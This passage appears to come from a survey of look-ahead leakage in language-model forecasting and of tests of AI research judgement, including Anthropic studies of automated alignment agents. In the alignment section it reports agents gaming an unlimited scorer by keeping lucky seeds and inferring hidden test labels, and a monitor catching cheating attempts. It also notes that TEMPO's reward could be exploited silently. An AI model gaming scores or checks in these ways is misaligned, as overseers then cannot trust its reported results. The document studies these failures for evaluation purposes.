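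To test the methods, the researchers deliberately leaked outcomes into training text. They trained two copies of one model on 95 million tokens each, including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The two texts were the same except that only the first copy's reports stated the outcomes. The copies did equally well on questions with no reports. One report improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 repetitions of it improved the score by 0.063. Among the most heavily leaked questions, the benefit was 13 times as large for the hardest fifth as for the easiest, because a model gains little from knowing an outcome it would have predicted anyway.

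The jump method detected the planted leak at the right date but estimated its size at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which biased the first copy too far toward answering "no". As a result, it did worse on later questions, which widened the jump.

Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared its forecasts with ones that two older OpenAI models had made in real time, and found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 training cutoff. A second comparison found a jump of only 0.034, which was not significant, possibly because the models in that comparison had memorised some of the same outcomes. They found no significant leakage in five other models, but the smallest inflation those tests could reliably detect was about 0.05 to 0.10, so they may have missed smaller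 leaks.

### Dating the claims in a rationale

Another approach looks for later information in the reasons a model gives. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, break a rationale into single claims and find the earliest date on which each was public. They then remove claims in various combinations to see how much each one moves the forecast. The leakage score is

$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

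where $\phi_i$ is the influence of claim $i$ (its Shapley value, or average effect over all orders of adding the claims) and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the claim became public too late and 0 otherwise. If three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is too late, the score is 60%, even though two of the three claims are legitimate.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,942 questions that had resolved before all the models' training cutoffs and 827 that resolved after them. When the models had only an instruction to respect the date, the leakage scores were 1.0–5.2% on the old questions and at most 0.6% on the new ones. When the models could also use a search engine restricted to earlier dates, the scores rose to 4.7–13.1% on the old questions and 17–18% on the new ones. The models could not have learned the outcomes of the new questions in training, so those leaks must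 have come from the search results.

The researchers also built TimeSPEC, a program that checks each claim, searches again when it finds one that is too late, and bases the final forecast only on claims that passed. It reduced the scores on the old questions to between 0.8% and 1.8%, and was at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than unchecked search. But a claim audit covers only what the model writes down. The clean rationales in the study by Li and colleagues would have passed, although the forecasts behind them were still too good.

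### How search engines let later facts through

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, examined 38,879 pages that Google returned for 393 forecasting questions, with each search limited to pages from before the question opened. A third of the pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave major evidence about the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page stated the outcome outright. The corresponding figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%.

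Some pages had changed since they first appeared. For instance, a missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. An old article could also have recent headlines beside it, and one page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Missing information can also reveal an answer, as when a timeline of US-Iran conflict runs to 2025 without mentioning a war.

Leaks can greatly improve a model's forecasting score. On 93 questions for which the search had returned the answer, a model scored 0.242 (lower is better) when it read only clean pages, barely better than always answering 50%, and 0.108 when it read only pages with strong leaks. These questions were the worst cases, so leaks would improve the average score less in a typical test.

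Filtering the results with another language model can remove most leaks, but it also discards clean results and misses some leaks. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a filter removed 320 of 341 leaking results, along with 577 of 1,931 clean ones. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of the results that passed its filter still leaked. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster that read 50 such results would have about a 50% chance of reading at least one that leaked.

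Searching for papers carries the same risk. A preprint's page usually shows the latest abstract, and a journal's page may list later papers that cite the article.

### Training a model to respect the date

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, May 2026) trains a model to avoid evidence from after a cutoff date. The model writes several answers to a question, each with a list of dated claims. If any answer contains a claim from after the cutoff, training rewards the answers only for having fewer such claims. If none does, training rewards accuracy.

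They tried this with two models on three tasks: ranking stocks, predicting athletes' salaries and predicting court decisions. The share of claims that leaked fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Leakage was higher with date-filtered search than with an instruction alone in four of the six combinations of model and task. For salaries, the search raised one model's leakage from 8.1% to 18.2% because it found the contracts themselves.

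TEMPO was more accurate than the untrained model in five of the six combinations. TimeSPEC leaked less than TEMPO in five of the six, but it has to search and check each time it answers, while TEMPO needs about six hours of training for each model and task and then takes no more computation than usual. TEMPO may have a serious weakness, because it penalises only the late claims that appear in the answer and also rewards accuracy on questions whose outcomes the model may already know. A model could earn both rewards by using what it remembers without stating it, and counting late claims would not detect this.

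### Models trained on dated text

The most reliable way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to never train on it. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages collected by that year. They also used that year's pages to build the examples that teach each model to follow instructions, since ordinary examples might contain later facts.

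The models then judged whether 61,290 news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. In the clean test, the model from the previous year judged each year's headlines. A headline judged one standard deviation more favourable went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points) higher. When the 2024 model judged all the headlines, the difference was 33.0 basis points. The Sharpe ratio, which measures a strategy's return against its risk, rose from 3.20 to 3.65. Training on later text improved the results by roughly 15%, so most of the apparent skill did not depend on it. Larger models can memorise more, so later text could inflate their results more.

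Training on later data does not always improve a model's forecasts. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on stock returns up to different years. In 18 of 20 US comparisons, models trained on later returns forecast less accurately than models that were not. With training data from around the world, later returns typically improved accuracy slightly. These models were trained on numbers, not on written accounts of what had happened, so the result is weak evidence about language models trained on such accounts. It does mean that finding later data in a model's training set is not enough to show that its score is too high.

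### What carries over to research topics

Almost all these measurements come from finance and general forecasting. Leakage should also occur with research topics, because it requires only that the training data describe the outcome. It may even happen more directly there, because the outcome of a concept forecast is itself text (the first abstract to mention both concepts), whereas stock prices reach the training data through news reports.

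Leakage probably varies with how much people wrote about a topic. A combination from one obscure paper may leave little trace, while one that started a popular line of research will recur in surveys, tutorials and thousands of later abstracts. Leakage should therefore be worst in tests that ask which topics will become influential, such as the citation forecasts that Gu and Krenn made with their network.

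Memory should also matter more at the top of a ranking than for the AUC. Very few pairs connect, so nearly every connection is a surprise, and memory helps most with surprises. A model that remembers only a few dozen new links could put them all in its first hundred suggestions with hardly any change in its AUC.

The size of the inflation in stock-return forecasts does not carry over to forecasts of research topics. Stock returns are very hard to predict, so even a little memory of the outcomes can greatly improve the score of a forecaster with little real skill. Concept links are much easier to predict from popularity, so memory can improve the overall score less. Measuring the inflation for research topics would require the same kinds of comparison using scientific papers.

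### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that resolve after the training cutoff | memory of the outcome | leaks through search | waiting for answers |
| Models trained on dated text | all later knowledge, whether or not the model states it | errors in the dates | a new model for each date, and weaker models |
| Anonymised inputs | memories that a name brings up | memories that the context brings up | loss of real information |
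| Output audits | later facts in the rationale | memory that affects the forecast silently | extra searches and model calls, and some wrongly rejected evidence |
| Memory probes | outcomes that the model can recall on request | how much the score is inflated | one short query per item, with access to the model's probabilities |

Questions about events after the model's training data end are the best choice when the answers come quickly, and they need no assumptions about how the model's memory works. Research topics are harder to test this way because a link between them may take years to form. If a model's training data run to the end of 2026, nobody can check its five-year forecasts until the end of 2031, when few people will want to use the model. Forecasts for the next six or twelve months are more practical, though they favour combinations that scientists are already working on.

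Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date can be tested without waiting for new outcomes, but current ones are too weak to be much use for forecasting research. DatedGPT scored 23% to 24% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four choices per question, which is no better than guessing. These small models are more useful for estimating how much text from after the cutoff changes a score than for suggesting what to study.

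Anonymising the input can remove useful information, so the drop in accuracy that follows is not a clean measure of look-ahead bias. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a model to predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from transcripts dated after its training cutoff. The forecasts were worse when they hid names and figures, even though the model could not have remembered the outcomes. The meaning of a fact can depend on the company, since laying off 10,000 people may be a sign of collapse at a struggling retailer but of good management at a profitable technology company. Concept names are even harder to give up, because a language model's main advantage is that it can use what the words mean. The Science4Cast organisers could hide them because entrants worked only with links.

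The memory probe that Gao and colleagues ran on Kodak gives the model only a company's name and a date, then measures how much probability it assigns to "up" or "down" instead of "unknown". That probability stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024, which is after the training cutoff. Before the cutoff, the model's reading of headlines predicted returns better where the probe showed more memory, and this pattern disappeared after the cutoff. The test can show that memory affects forecasts, but not by how much.

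The probe would be harder to interpret for research topics, because a model can guess from the names of two concepts whether someone has combined them. A confident "yes" could therefore come from memorization or from inference. A company's name and a date give no basis for guessing whether its shares rose, so a confident answer there suggests memorization. Researchers already disagree about what one such probe shows in a study of AI safety papers.

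Output audits like the one in ForeSci, a test of research foresight, are still worth running because they catch obvious violations and show where they came from. For a model that can search, a practical test would use questions that resolve after the model's release and replace live search with a frozen archive of papers. An audit could then check the archive for wrongly dated documents. Scores on older questions could still be useful for comparing versions of a program if the researcher reports them separately and adjusts them for leakage where a suitable clean model exists.

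## Tests of language models' foresight about research

Several tests from 2026 apply these precautions to forecasts of research. They give a language model the literature up to some date and compare its answers with what scientists published afterwards. The models usually beat simple baselines, but by modest margins, and they predict the problems researchers take up far more often than the methods researchers use.

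### Writing the abstract of next year's paper

For *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected about 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025, using the first year for training and the second for testing. Five of the seven tasks concern a particular future paper: writing its title and abstract, naming the first author's co-authors, picking the earlier papers it will build on, predicting its citations over 12 months, and predicting which earlier papers will be influential alongside it in later work. The other two are to predict how the share of papers on each of 202 topics, or on each pair of topics, will change from one year to the next.

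Author and citation data are taken as of each paper's publication date, so later citations cannot leak in. But the rule for selecting topic pairs uses data from the test year. It includes a pair if it has at least ten papers in either the training year or the test year, so an included pair with only three papers in the training year must have at least ten in the test year. A concept list that counts later papers has the same kind of look-ahead.

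For the writing task, a model reads the titles and abstracts of the references most central to the future paper, about three on average. GPT-5 then grades the result from 1 to 10 by its similarity to the real abstract. A paraphrase of the real abstract scores 10, and a random paper from the same category scores 1.27. GPT-5's own attempts averaged 5.64, the best result without extra material. But simply handing back one of the supplied references, chosen at random, scores 4.31. GPT-5 therefore covered only 23% of the distance between copying a reference and restating the actual paper. Two smaller models that the researchers trained for the task scored about 4.0, worse than copying. (GPT-5 might favour its own style as a grader, but the ranking of models was similar with other graders.)

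The reference list is also a large hint that no real forecaster would have. One target paper detects unanswerable questions by finding a direction in a language model's internal activity. Its references included a paper on unanswerable questions and another on linear structure inside language models. A GPT-5 agent with access to the earlier literature combined the two ideas and scored 9. On a smaller sample, GPT-5's score rose from 5.62 with about three references to 6.89 with all 35 or so.

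Choosing the references is much harder. When the agent knew only the authors and the date, about 7% of its top picks were among the paper's central references. The standard methods for predicting co-authors had a similar weakness and found almost none who had never worked with the first author before. The score of 5.64 measures how well a model can develop an idea after someone else has chosen the references.

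Ajith and colleagues also simulated a year of research. Starting from the literature available on October 1, 2024, their program chose teams and references for about 250 papers a day, and GPT-5 wrote the abstracts. Each day's papers were added to the literature that later papers could build on. The simulated papers were less diverse than real ones from the same months, and they became less novel as the year went on. That decline largely disappeared when the researchers compared the papers only with literature from before the simulation, so the program was repeating its own earlier output more than old human work. The simulated teams and reference lists were more varied than real ones, so the lower diversity probably arose when GPT-5 wrote the abstracts.

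### More evidence, similar judgement

A research team usually has to choose between broad options before it has a reference list. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such choices with 500 tasks in four areas of AI. A model must predict which direction will gain momentum, find the bottleneck holding back a subfield, rank research options for a team, or choose a suitable conference for a project, with 125 tasks of each type. It has no web access and can consult only papers from before the cutoff date, which is September 30, 2025 for most tasks. The answers come from papers from the following months.

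Three agent systems searched the archive of thousands of papers and worked through each task in several steps, while plain models answered without documents. Averaged over four underlying models, the plain models scored about 0.62 out of 1 for matching later developments and the agents about 0.64. The agents had a larger advantage in persuasiveness, 0.05, as scored by a program trained on human reviewers' ratings.

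In one answer, an agent had to rank research options, including better evaluation of embodied AI, meaning systems that act in a physical or simulated environment. It ranked that option last because the tools were immature. It scored 0.892 for supporting its decisions with evidence but only 0.200 for matching the future, because the reference answer draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact and treats the lack of good evaluation as the most urgent problem.

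Tian and colleagues compared answers with the reference decisions on 80 tasks and found that agents often confused a cause with a symptom or recommended work at the wrong stage of maturity. Adding checks for such errors before the final answer raised the score for matching the future by 0.028, slightly more than the agents' original advantage over plain models.

These scores may overstate the foresight of all the systems. The researchers kept only tasks whose answers seemed inferable from earlier evidence, which excludes pure surprises. But they judged this with later papers available, and a development often looks more predictable once it has happened.

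### Matching ideas to later papers

In other tests, models propose ideas freely and researchers then look for similar papers. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) used Llama 3.3 to write 200 ideas on ten AI topics as if the date were June 2023. The model started from a published paper and retrieved related work for half of the ideas, and received only a topic name for the rest.

The matching rule compares the embedding of each idea with those of the later papers. A paper matches if it is among the 20 nearest to the idea and its cosine similarity is at least 0.96 out of a possible 1. Each matching paper then gets an impact score

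$$h = 0.6\,c + 0.4\,v$$

where $c$ is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the later papers, and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at a top conference and 0 otherwise. The idea receives the highest $h$ among its matches, or zero if it has none.

Ideas written with retrieval scored 0.297 on average and the others 0.119, a ratio of 2.5. A language model acting as judge had rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. The ratio depends heavily on the similarity threshold, rising from 1.1 at 0.93 to 3.8 at 0.965. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two groups well. The score also depends more on conferences than on citations. The median idea written with retrieval scored 0.403, which a top-conference paper would get with less than 1% of the maximum citation count.

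The more serious problem is that Llama 3.3's training cutoff, which Jiang gives as December 2023, falls six months after the test date. Jiang describes this gap as a safety margin against leakage, but it means the model may have read papers from the first six months of the 30-month period it was supposed to anticipate. One success that Jiang highlights is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators whose paper has 1,397 citations. It came out in August 2023, so the model could have known about it. Possible leakage does not by itself explain the difference between the two groups of ideas, because both came from the same model, but neither score is a clean measure of foresight. Rescoring the ideas against only papers from 2024 and 2025 would remove most of the overlap.

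Among the ideas written with retrieval, those that the judge rated as more novel scored lower (a rank correlation of −0.29). For the ideas written without retrieval, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel, but there are two other possible explanations. An unusual idea has fewer close neighbours of any kind, so it is less likely to match a paper even if it is good. The judge, Qwen3-32B, also dates from 2025 and may have been trained on many of the later papers, which would lead it to rate ideas that came true as less novel.

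*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared whole groups of proposals with whole research communities. Six language models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. The researchers then compared the ideas and cited work in the proposals with those in papers from January to August 2026.

To compare ideas, one language model summarises each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another judges whether two documents match on each item. An item has weight $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the share of human papers that match a similar paper on that item, so rarer matches count for more. Among human papers on machine learning systems, 43% matched on motivation and 4% on approach, so a shared approach counts almost four times as much as a shared motivation.

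By this measure, the proposals covered about 2% of the content of the 2026 papers. The papers covered about 12% of one another's content, so the models reached 18% of the human level. For citations they reached 26%. Each group had far more human papers than proposals, which gave the papers more chances to match. But when Zhong and colleagues added proposals to some groups until they matched the papers in number, the scores rose only slightly. Researchers writing in 2026 could also read each other's work during the year, and the test does not correct for this advantage.

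The models came much closer to the human papers on subjects than on methods. In one area, a group of DeepSeek agents covered about 95% of the human papers' use of task labels and 91% of their use of method labels, but only half of their use of specific task-method combinations. Even when an AI proposal and a human paper addressed the same problem, their solutions often differed. One human paper dealt with language models too large to keep entirely in fast memory, so that parts must be fetched from slower storage. Its solution was to train the model to reuse the parts already loaded. One AI proposal was instead to predict which parts would be needed and fetch them early, though another from the same AI model matched the human approach.

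None of the six models was a leading lab's strongest at the time, so the best current systems may do better. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas but received the lowest quality ratings from human reviewers, so a higher matching score does not always mean better proposals.

### The authors' own next steps

Published papers often end by recommending further work, which gives another way to test a model's choices. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 pairs of directions from 19 machine learning papers. Each pair contains one direction recommended in the paper itself and one recommended in a similar paper. A model reads the project's goal and results and chooses which direction to pursue next. It sees each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

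Eight models saw each pair in both orders. They chose the authors' direction both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, and the other direction both times for 15.0% to 36.2%. Random choices would give 25% for each. In a small pilot, people chose the authors' direction 61% of the time, but each person saw only one order, so guessing would give 50%. When each order is counted separately, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the authors' direction 76% of the time, but on a larger set of pairs than people saw.

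Always choosing the direction whose wording is closer to the project description matches the authors' choice in 80% of the pairs, which is more often than any of the models did. Agreement with authors may therefore be weak evidence of deeper judgement. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choices as correct, and the other direction might have been better. Authors may also recommend work they never intend to do.

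### Checks for remembered outcomes

The table compares some of the models' stated training cutoffs, which are approximate, with the dates of the papers the models had to anticipate.

| Test | Later papers | Model | Stated training cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajith and colleagues | October 2024 – September 2025 | GPT-5 | September 30, 2024 |
| Ajith and colleagues | the same | GPT-5.2 | August 31, 2025 |
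| Tian and colleagues | from October 2025 | GPT-5.2 | August 31, 2025 |
| Jiang | June 2023 – December 2025 | Llama 3.3 | December 2023 |
| Zhong and colleagues | January – August 2026 | Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 |
| Zhong and colleagues | the same | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | March 2026 |

GPT-5's score of 5.64 should be fairly safe from leakage, because its training data end just before the test papers begin. Leakage is even less likely for the older GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 1, 2023, a year before the first test papers. It scored 4.71, which is also better than copying a reference. For three newer models, Ajith and colleagues compared papers from the month before each training cutoff with papers from the month after. GPT-5.2 fell from 5.71 to 5.60 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 5.05 to 5.01, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 4.90 to 5.06. If the test papers were spread evenly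 over the year, chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.3, so these results are no sign of leakage, but the comparison could miss a small leak. Memorization should also be weakest for papers posted just before the cutoff, because they have had little time to appear in other people's articles and discussions, while papers posted nearly a year before may have appeared in many.

Information from the future doesn't always help. Telling GPT-5 how many citations the target paper later received lowered its score to 5.37.

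Tian and colleagues instead searched all 5,000 outputs from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for the names of papers, methods, models, data sets and systems that became public only after the cutoff. They found 117 possible leaks, but manual review rejected all of them because the models had presented the named items as things to develop in future. The audit counts a later item as a leak only if the answer describes it as already existing. A model could therefore pass even if it had learned of a later method in training and proposed it as its own idea.

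An audit for names also cannot detect whether memorized papers influenced a choice. Many of the tasks ask a model to pick or rank options listed in the question. A model trained on a surge of papers about one option can rank it first and justify the ranking by citing only older papers. Tian and colleagues exclude shared concepts and mechanisms from the audit and state that they did not measure contamination of the training data. Their main protection is using models with stated cutoffs before September 30, 2025. But GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, more than two months into the period it had to forecast, so its stated cutoff must be accurate for this protection to work.

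Zhong and colleagues had a better comparison for one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Its training data end in March 2026, so it might have seen the earlier 2026 papers but could not have seen the later ones. Relative to the human level, it matched the ideas of the earlier papers better than those of the later ones in nine of 16 comparisons, about as often as expected by chance. Two models trained before 2026 also matched more ideas than the four newer models did. The models differ in too many ways for that result to rule out leakage, but leakage would raise their scores, so it cannot explain why they scored so far below the human level.

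### Good ideas that nobody pursued

Even without leakage, matching later papers penalises a good idea if nobody works on it. The chance that an idea produces a matching paper is roughly

$$P(\text{match}) = P(\text{someone tries it}) \times P(\text{it works} \mid \text{someone tries it})$$

Suppose one idea has an 80% chance of working, but only a 2% chance that anyone tries it before the test ends. Another has a 30% chance of working and a 50% chance that someone tries it. Their chances of a match are 1.6% and 15%, so the test favours the second idea by a factor of about nine. A researcher might well prefer the first, because it is more likely to work and nobody else is likely to do it. Short test periods make this bias worse, because they mostly reward work already under way.

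This problem is large. The human papers from 2026 covered only about 12% of one another's content, so if a model had proposed what a typical paper contributed and that paper had never been written, most of the proposal would have counted as a miss.

Jiang acknowledges that a score of zero does not make an idea bad and accepts the bias, because the test is meant to measure anticipation of real trends. That is reasonable for a forecast. But Jiang also suggests using the score as a target for improving systems that generate ideas. The bias would do more harm there, because a system trained to match future papers would learn to propose what many people were already about to do.

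Zhong and colleagues tested whether unmatched proposals are overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. They rated expected success from 0 to 100, and the averages were 71 for the human papers, 54 for the proposals that matched a paper, and 47 for the unmatched proposals. The researchers conclude that unmatched proposals tend to be weaker.

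This is limited evidence against the idea that the models have many neglected insights. Each group had only 48 proposals, and the overall ratings were almost the same, at 39 and 38. Reviewers recognised most of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have lowered their expectations. The comparison with human papers is also flawed, because reviewers saw abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked. Most importantly, the reviewers estimated success, and nobody carried out the proposals. According to Zhong and colleagues, earlier studies found that AI-written ideas initially had an advantage over human ones, which narrowed once researchers put the ideas into practice. Expectations can therefore be too high or too low, and a group with a low average rating can still include a few excellent ideas.

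### Forecasts fixed before the outcome

The surest way to keep outcomes out of a forecast is to publish it before they are known. Gu and Krenn did this, though perhaps not as a deliberate test. They ranked concept pairs that were still unlinked in January 2023 by expected citations, and their preprint appeared in February 2024. The three-year forecast period ended in January 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone has compared the ranking with the outcomes.

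That comparison would be cleaner than their backtest, because the concept list contains at most a few weeks of later information instead of several years. A researcher could take the highest-ranked pairs, count their joint papers and citations by January 2026, and do the same for a ranking based only on how many links each concept had in January 2023. If the two rankings did equally well, the neural network would have added little to what popularity alone predicts.

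Scoring some of the less obvious predictions separately would be useful. Gu and Krenn note that their method can also select pairs of concepts that have high expected impact but little in common or few citations so far. Success on these pairs would be harder to attribute to popularity, though a failure might only mean that nobody had tried the combination.

Newer benchmarks could make this kind of test routine. Zhong and colleagues run a public leaderboard that compares proposals written now with papers that come out later. Ajith and colleagues can extend their data set to new papers. With both approaches, a model can't remember the outcome if its forecasts are recorded before the papers come out, but neither approach can score an idea that nobody pursues.

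### Experiments that nobody has run

One way around that limitation is to let the model choose experiments and then run them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this with eight new, unreleased AI research tasks, including selecting training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each experiment was run only after a model or a human expert chose it, so no training data could have contained the results.

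The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment, and a separate AI model writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result. The researcher then decides what to try next. The coding model is the same in every run, which separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt has 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two on each task, worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

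The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the processor time the model needed. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn call this experimental taste, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first among 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The comparison favored the experts, because a model's score averaged all its attempts while the human standard used only the best one. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months.

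These results show much stronger research judgement than the tests based on matching later papers, but they concern a different skill. The tasks specify the problem and provide a quick, reliable score, so a model can learn from each attempt. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

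They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of the experiments and earlier results in the same run. The models' error has fallen about halfway from that of simply repeating the previous score to the minimum set by random variation. These forecasts of research results don't depend on what other scientists choose to study.

In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Most of the successful work was fairly conventional. A language model classified 540 of the AI submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. It found none among the human submissions either, of which 20% adjusted an existing method, 72% combined existing methods and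 8% changed part of one.

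## Choosing directions in automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AI agents now do parts of it, from proposing methods to running experiments, and some researchers want them to take over more. Anthropic published two studies of such agents in 2026. In both, as in TasteVal, people chose the problem and the measure of success before the agents started.

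### Weak-to-strong supervision, April 2026

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a small version of this problem, which was to train a strong model using only labels from a much weaker one. They measured success by the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

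where $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $s$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and $c$ is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

The researchers chose the models, the data and the measure. They gave each of nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents did the rest of the work, sharing findings and code with each other. They worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method had a PGR of 0.97 on data about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

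The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some reran a method with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set. A backtest has the same fault when its settings are chosen on the test period.

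Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which the researchers applied two of the methods to new subjects and adjusted only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers found no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but they tried only one of the leading methods there, with a simple way of scoring.

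### Ten alignment failures, August 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, kept their final tests further from the agents. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, and picked a small open model to repair for each. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, decided which training methods and data to try, and trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time.

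The agents' score was based on three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%, so the geometric mean penalized methods that neglected a benchmark.

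The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Nobody told them about a further benchmark, and the operating system blocked their access to its files. They also had to describe each method in writing before training, and the system froze the description so that they could not change it once they knew the result. The last test was Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another.

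Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements largely held up in tests with Petri and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

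The study's other version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that the repairs made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because it could only detect drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150 attempts.

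They then ran a fairer test of who should choose the direction. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own. The two groups did about equally well, but in the April study, agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. The August agents were newer and began with a shared literature review, which may be why they needed less help. However, a "direction" in this test was the first method to try on a given failure, and researchers had still decided which failures to work on.

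### A good score and a good goal

Neither study can show whether agents would choose good goals, because researchers set every agent's goal. To measure that skill, an experiment would have to compare the goals that different choosers pick. Suppose solving one problem is worth 1 and solving another is worth 10. An agent that closes 90% of the gap on the first problem achieves 0.9, while an agent that closes only 20% of the gap on the second achieves 2, and so does more good despite its lower score.

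Some important problems have no score. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may lack a benchmark because it is rare, or because it was too minor in weaker models to justify one. An agent looking for a score to improve would never pick such a failure to work on. Agents may also go wrong when a score exists. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, reports that models given a metric often misunderstood what the task was for.

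Anthropic suggests that volume might make up for agents' lack of research taste, since they can try far more ideas than a person. That is plausible when each trial returns a trustworthy score. If useless directions can score as well as valuable ones, more trials only produce more high-scoring directions. Anthropic says the April result is not a sign that models are "general-purpose alignment scientists", because it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

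### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement about directions more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. In the final test, a model is given 92 pairs of proposals and has to pick the one in each pair that a particular researcher preferred. That researcher was strongly confident and had scored the preferred proposal at least two points higher.

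Claude Fable 5 did this for 60% of the pairs, the best result among 19 models. Baig and colleagues estimate that other safety researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

Both figures are uncertain. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. The human estimate comes from 85 pairs, so its interval is about 68% to 86%. These intervals assume that the pairs are independent, but the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times, so the real uncertainty is larger. Fable 5 was also the best of many models, and if 19 models guessed at random and independently, the top score would average about 60%.

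Two results give better reason to think that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on each answer. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it was right 69% of the time, more than three standard errors above chance. That leaves only about four correct answers among the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more closely, although they were instructed not to focus on that.

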